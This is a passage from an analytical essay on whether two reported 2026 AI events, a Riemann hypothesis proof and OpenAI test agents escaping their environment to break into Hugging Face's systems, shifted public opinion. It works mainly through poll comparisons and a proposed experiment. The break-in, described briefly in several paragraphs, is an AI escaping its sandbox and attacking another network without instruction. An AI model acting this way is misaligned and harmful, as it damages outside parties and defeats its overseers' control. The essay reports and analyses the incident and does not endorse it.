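Yudkowsky later called the Riemann hypothesis a canary in a coal mine, a different kind of warning that reaches only people who are watching for it and know what it means. The proof may have warned people who follow AI closely, but it can't have created common knowledge that machines had surpassed humans, because prominent mathematicians publicly disagreed about whether it counted as mathematics.

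### An incident or an achievement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such an incident is in some ways more persuasive than an achievement, because anyone can understand a break-in, the victim can confirm it, and it embarrasses the company responsible. A reader who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating Claude's part in the Riemann proof has less reason to suspect OpenAI of inventing a security failure. However, critics of the industry have long complained that frightening stories also advertise how powerful its products are.

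But an incident is mostly evidence of danger. AI agents can break into a network without being smarter than the people who defend it. A reader could conclude from the break-in that AI companies are careless, that computer networks are badly defended, or that the agents are superhuman hackers. Only the last conclusion is about surpassing people, and supporting it would require a comparison with the best human hackers.

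The polls don't show that the break-in changed opinion much. Most of the gap between the 52 per cent who were concerned in Fox News's March poll and the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac University's September poll could come from the wording. Fox News counted people who were extremely or very concerned. Quinnipiac also counted the "somewhat concerned", who made up 35 of its 73 points, and asked about human survival instead of control.

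Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a better guide because the same pollster asked it before and after the July break-in. In September 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Answers about pace were also stable, at 63, 71 and 65 per cent before July and 64 per cent afterwards. Even before the break-in, the two Economist/YouGov readings differed by 6 points within a few weeks, so a change of that size after July would have meant little. Sampling error alone is considerable. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 5 points (√(3.5² + 3.5²)).

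The break-in could therefore have moved opinion by a few points without anyone noticing. Some people may also have gone from mild to serious worry, which a question about whether AI is moving too fast would not measure. And if the figures had jumped, the break-in would have been one of several possible causes. Musk and Altman declared in the same month that the singularity had arrived, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in early September, and warnings about rogue agents continued up to Quinnipiac's second poll.

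That second poll, taken two months after AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to, also asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Without results for the same question from before July, we can't tell whether the share choosing agents had grown.

Repeated surveys would make such comparisons easier. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked roughly 1,300 adults the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, and reports the answers separately for heavier and lighter users of AI. The second round was too early to capture most of the reaction to the break-in, but another round with the same questions could be compared with both.

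An experiment could separate the effect of an incident from that of an achievement. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a news report about the break-in, one about the Riemann proof or one about something unrelated, then ask everyone whether AI reasons better than the best humans and, separately, how worried they are. If 17 per cent of those who read the unrelated report said AI was better, about 980 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 22 per cent, by the same standards as the hospital trial. Many participants would already have heard of both events, so a new incident and a new proof would work better. The researchers should also ask again a month later to see whether any change in opinion has lasted.
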